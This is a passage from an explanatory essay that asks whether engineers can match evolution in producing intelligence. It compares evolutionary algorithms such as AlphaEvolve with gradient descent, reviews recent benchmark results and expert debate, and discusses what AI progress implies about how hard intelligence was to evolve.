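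No engineer could run that many trials, but even 10<sup>40</sup> is tiny beside the number of possible genomes. A DNA strand as long as ours, three billion letters, has about 10<sup>1.8 billion</sup> possible sequences. Baum concluded that evolution can't have searched them by brute force. It must have relied on some structure in the problem, such as good designs lying close to other good designs, and engineers can exploit that structure too.

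Engineers, unlike evolution, can choose what to select for and think about a change before they make it. They can also borrow designs. A laboratory can copy a rival's published technique within weeks, whereas a useful gene that appears in crows can't spread to apes. Finally, engineers can save a trained network, copy it and continue training it. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that the animals in a generation learn a great deal, through many billions of steps, but that this learning is lost when they die.

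Engineers' biggest advantage over evolution may be gradient descent. Suppose a network has *n* adjustable settings, and you want to know how a small change to each would affect its score. Testing the changes one at a time takes *n* + 1 trials. Backpropagation, the calculation behind gradient descent, finds all *n* effects together with roughly the computation of three trials. For a network with 100 billion settings, that is about 30 billion times less computation.

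Gradient descent usually saves much less computation when compared with a good evolutionary algorithm, which can find helpful random changes without testing every setting separately. Still, a supporter of the argument from evolutionary algorithms was looking for a search about ten billion times more efficient than natural selection, and gradient descent might plausibly come close. But it needs a score that varies smoothly with the settings, whereas natural selection only needs some animals to leave more offspring than others.

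### What artificial evolution has built

Yampolskiy reviewed the field in 2018 and found that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help, although selection should be able to write a modest computer program if it can design a brain. He counted a program as non-trivial if an experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it, and "from scratch" ruled out starting with an existing version of the program.

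The results he found were far below this standard. One system needed 5,700 generations to produce a program that prints "hi", and that program contained stray characters. The system needed more than six million generations to produce one that prints "I love all humans". Another review, which Yampolskiy quotes, found that evolved programs never contained more than two nested loops.

Yampolskiy considered several explanations, including incompetent programmers and an error in Darwin's theory, and favoured a lack of computing power. But he also wrote that working programs are scattered across a huge space with no gradual path between them. Which explanation is right matters for the evolutionary argument, because faster computers will eventually make up for a lack of computing power but may not help if the trouble is that code is brittle. In that case engineers should evolve something else, such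 as neural networks, because slightly changing one connection in a network hardly affects its behaviour, while changing one character of a program often stops it from running.

The shortage of computing power is even worse than one of Yampolskiy's sources makes it look. He quotes Matt Mahoney's estimate that evolving humans took about 10<sup>50</sup> operations, counting the copying of DNA and the making of proteins in all living cells. Mahoney expected the world's computers to be this powerful by about 2080 if they became ten times faster every five years. But it seems they would then only match the *speed* of the living world, about 10<sup>33</sup> operations per second, so rerunning evolution would take three billion years. To finish in a year, they would have to be nine or ten orders of magnitude faster, which at the same rate of growth wouldn't happen until almost 2130.

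Evolutionary algorithms have done better on smaller problems. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* reports that by 2013 they rivalled human designers at tasks such as controlling finless rockets and patching software bugs, though their solutions tended to be limited in complexity.

An experiment with Avida shows how much the choice of rewards matters. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues tried to evolve programs that could perform a logical operation needing at least 19 instructions. The operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when they also rewarded simpler operations, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only the complicated one. Someone who wants to evolve a mind would similarly need to know which simpler abilities to reward and in what order, and animals are a rough guide to this.

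In recent systems, the variations come from a language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain how one of them, AlphaEvolve, works:

1. The user supplies a scoring program, which plays the part of natural selection, and a starting program that is usually naive.
2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to the language model.
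3. The model writes altered versions, which are the mutations.
4. The scoring program runs and scores them, the good ones join the population, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaEvolve has made real discoveries. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, normally takes 64 multiplications. The mathematician Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that needs 49. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced one that needs 48 and works when the entries are complex numbers. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's short-term storage, work that had previously taken people months. These are the company's own accounts, but anyone can check a matrix method by multiplying it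 out.

People still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve's language model can also already program before the search starts, because it was trained on code that people wrote.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, studied 121 runs of four similar systems to see where the improvements came from. About 30% of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. On the mathematical tasks, the best program was typically only six generations from the starting one. The researchers also took programs from the middle of these runs and let an ordinary optimiser adjust their numbers, with 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 cases, the result matched or beat the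 best program from the whole run.

Much of the apparent evolution was therefore tuning, and the larger ideas came mostly from the language model. When the researchers gave a model the prompt that had led to a breakthrough, it almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically scored about three-quarters as high. No one has used a computer to evolve anything with the general abilities of a mouse. Selection helps these systems, but they are poor evidence that it could build a mind from scratch.

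Yampolskiy's question is nevertheless somewhat less compelling now, because language models can write non-trivial software, including programs that would take a person many hours. They learned to do this by gradient descent on human code, with little use of evolutionary algorithms.

### What trained systems can do

AI companies train their leading systems by gradient descent, first to predict the next word in a huge collection of text and then on tasks that a program or a person can mark. These systems' scores on difficult tests have risen quickly. When the most difficult part of FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematical problems, appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version.

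ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best AI score was below 1% when the test appeared in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7% on the ARC Prize Foundation's standard set-up (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026).

These systems have probably used 13 to 15 orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra's evolution anchor. Even the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, which Epoch AI put at about 946 megawatts, would need to run for around a year to narrow the gap to 13 orders of magnitude.

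The largest AI training runs have used at least a few hundred times a human lifetime's computation, fairly close to Cotra's lifetime anchor of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI notes that she gave that anchor a weight of only 5%. If human-level AI arrives at roughly the present scale, the anchor she trusted least will have been the closest. This comparison makes the anchor look somewhat more accurate than it was, because her totals assumed the algorithms of 2020, and newer ones get more out of each FLOP.

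There are good reasons to doubt that these systems have reached human level. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task a system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its test tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. That is impressive, but an employee who failed half of their two-day tasks would soon lose their job.

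Research takes longer than two days and is harder to grade. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents unpublished research questions in two case studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

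The tests have problems too. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 and, on the same day, 99.9% with a different set-up that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The score therefore depends on the surrounding software as well as the model. ARC Prize did not claim that either result amounted to human-level AI. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath.

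Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, say that leading tests often become too easy within two years, and that test questions have turned up in training data. (Language models drafted most of their report, under the direction of human researchers.) They also show how much forecasts depend on the definition used. In a large survey of experts, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour.

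Today's AI systems are already better than an average person at most tasks that can be written down, finished in a day and graded. They probably don't yet match one across nearly all cognitive tasks, because much of what people do involves working for weeks and learning from mistakes along the way.

### Evolution, a lifetime or neither

A system trained on human writing has not repeated what evolution did. Its training data exist only because evolution produced people, who then spent thousands of years building a culture. The table compares evolution with training on human writing.

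| | Evolution | One human life | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it starts from | The first simple nervous systems | A brain that evolution shaped | Random settings in a network that engineers designed |
| What it changes | Genes (about 750 megabytes in people) | 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses | Billions of settings or more |
| Feedback | Survival and offspring | The results of actions, and other people | The next word in a text, then marks on tasks |
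| Computation in FLOP | 10<sup>41</sup> (Cotra) | 10<sup>24</sup> | A few times 10<sup>26</sup> for the largest runs of 2025 |

Three AI researchers discussed the comparison in interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in late 2025. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. According to *Richard Sutton on Dwarkesh Patel* (2026), he thinks language models are not on the path to AI because they imitate people and don't learn from experience. He takes animals as his model of intelligence, and no animal learns mainly from examples of the correct output. On this view, training on text resembles neither evolution nor the learning an animal does in its lifetime.

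Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied on 1 October 2025 in an essay called *Animals vs Ghosts*. He argued that animals don't learn from nothing either. A zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution has already supplied most of the ability, and with a randomly set network it would only twitch. In remarks that MarketNews reposted, he wrote that "we are not going to re-run evolution" but that engineers can start instead from "mountains of internet documents". He called the first stage of training "our crappy evolution" and said that more animal-like learning would follow. He thought the result would be a different kind of intelligence, a "ghost" distilled from human writing. *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts* quotes his suggestion that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds.

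Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that training on text is meant to do the work of both evolution and childhood but differs a good deal from each. He said that a teenager has seen a tiny fraction of a language model's data and knows much less, yet understands what he knows more deeply. Sutskever argued that evolution may have given people a head start in seeing and moving, but hardly in mathematics or programming, which are too recent. People still learn them quickly and reliably, which suggests that the brain has a better general way of learning than language models have. *Richard Sutton on Dwarkesh Patel* contrasts Sutskever with Sutton because Sutskever would keep language models as a base and add the ability to go on learning.

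Patel disagreed with Sutton in a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He compared human text to fossil fuels, which will also run out but didn't lead civilisation to a dead end. He also argued that imitation is a form of reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one word or word fragment. He expects language models to reach human level first and then build the kind of successors Sutton wants.

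Karpathy's comparison seems right that text spares the system from starting with nothing, but text and genes supply different things. The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, so evolution must have found mostly a plan for a brain that learns well. Training on text stores a great deal of what people have already learned and apparently produces a much less efficient learner. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion words and word fragments, whereas someone who heard or read 150 words a minute for eight hours a day would take in about half a billion words in 20 years.

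Engineers thus seem to have reached many of evolution's results without finding its method of learning. Sutton and Sutskever both think that method matters, though they disagree about whether language models are a good place to add it.

### What this does to the evolutionary argument

The argument from evolutionary algorithms is almost untested. Nobody has rerun evolution, and AlphaEvolve is a short search that uses a model that can already program. If human-level AI arrives with 10<sup>28</sup> or 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, whether anyone could afford 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP will no longer matter in practice, but the question will remain unanswered.

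Engineers have now done much of what evolution did, and quickly, which supports the weakest premise of the argument from problem difficulty, that engineers can do what evolution did. But this progress has also started to make the argument superfluous, as Shulman and Bostrom warned that confidence in engineers could. Someone who once gave engineers an 80% chance of success if intelligence was not hard to evolve, and 20% if it was, might now say 95% and 85%. If they consider the two cases equally likely, learning that intelligence was not hard to evolve would now raise their estimate of success by five percentage points instead of 30.

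Progress in AI is also some evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. If Hard Intelligence were true, it would be surprising for researchers to find a workable algorithm after a few decades of work with fairly simple networks. Our own existence doesn't guarantee that they would find one, so the selection effect doesn't apply to this evidence. Suppose the progress so far is five times as likely if intelligence is non-hard as if it is hard. Someone who follows SSA and began with even odds should then put the chance that it is non-hard at about 83%.

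Reliance on human text weakens this inference, possibly by a lot. Copying a sonnet is much easier than writing one, and a system that learns from intelligent people's writing may show only that intelligence is easy to copy. If that lowered the factor from five to two, the chance would be 67%. Systems that learn without human examples are better evidence. AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind introduced in 2017, became better than any person at chess and Go by playing against itself, but both games have fixed rules and a clear winner. A system that acquired broad abilities in a simulated world without human text would be much stronger evidence, but nobody has built one.

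The evolutionary argument would matter again if progress stalled. Sutton expects systems trained on text to level off below human level, and Yudkowsky wrongly expected them to level off at about the standard of GPT-4. If they did level off, direct evidence from engineering would count for less, and people would again have to ask whether some other method could work. Evolution produced brains that learn from far less data than any language model needs, so at least one better method exists, but nobody knows how long engineers would take to find it.
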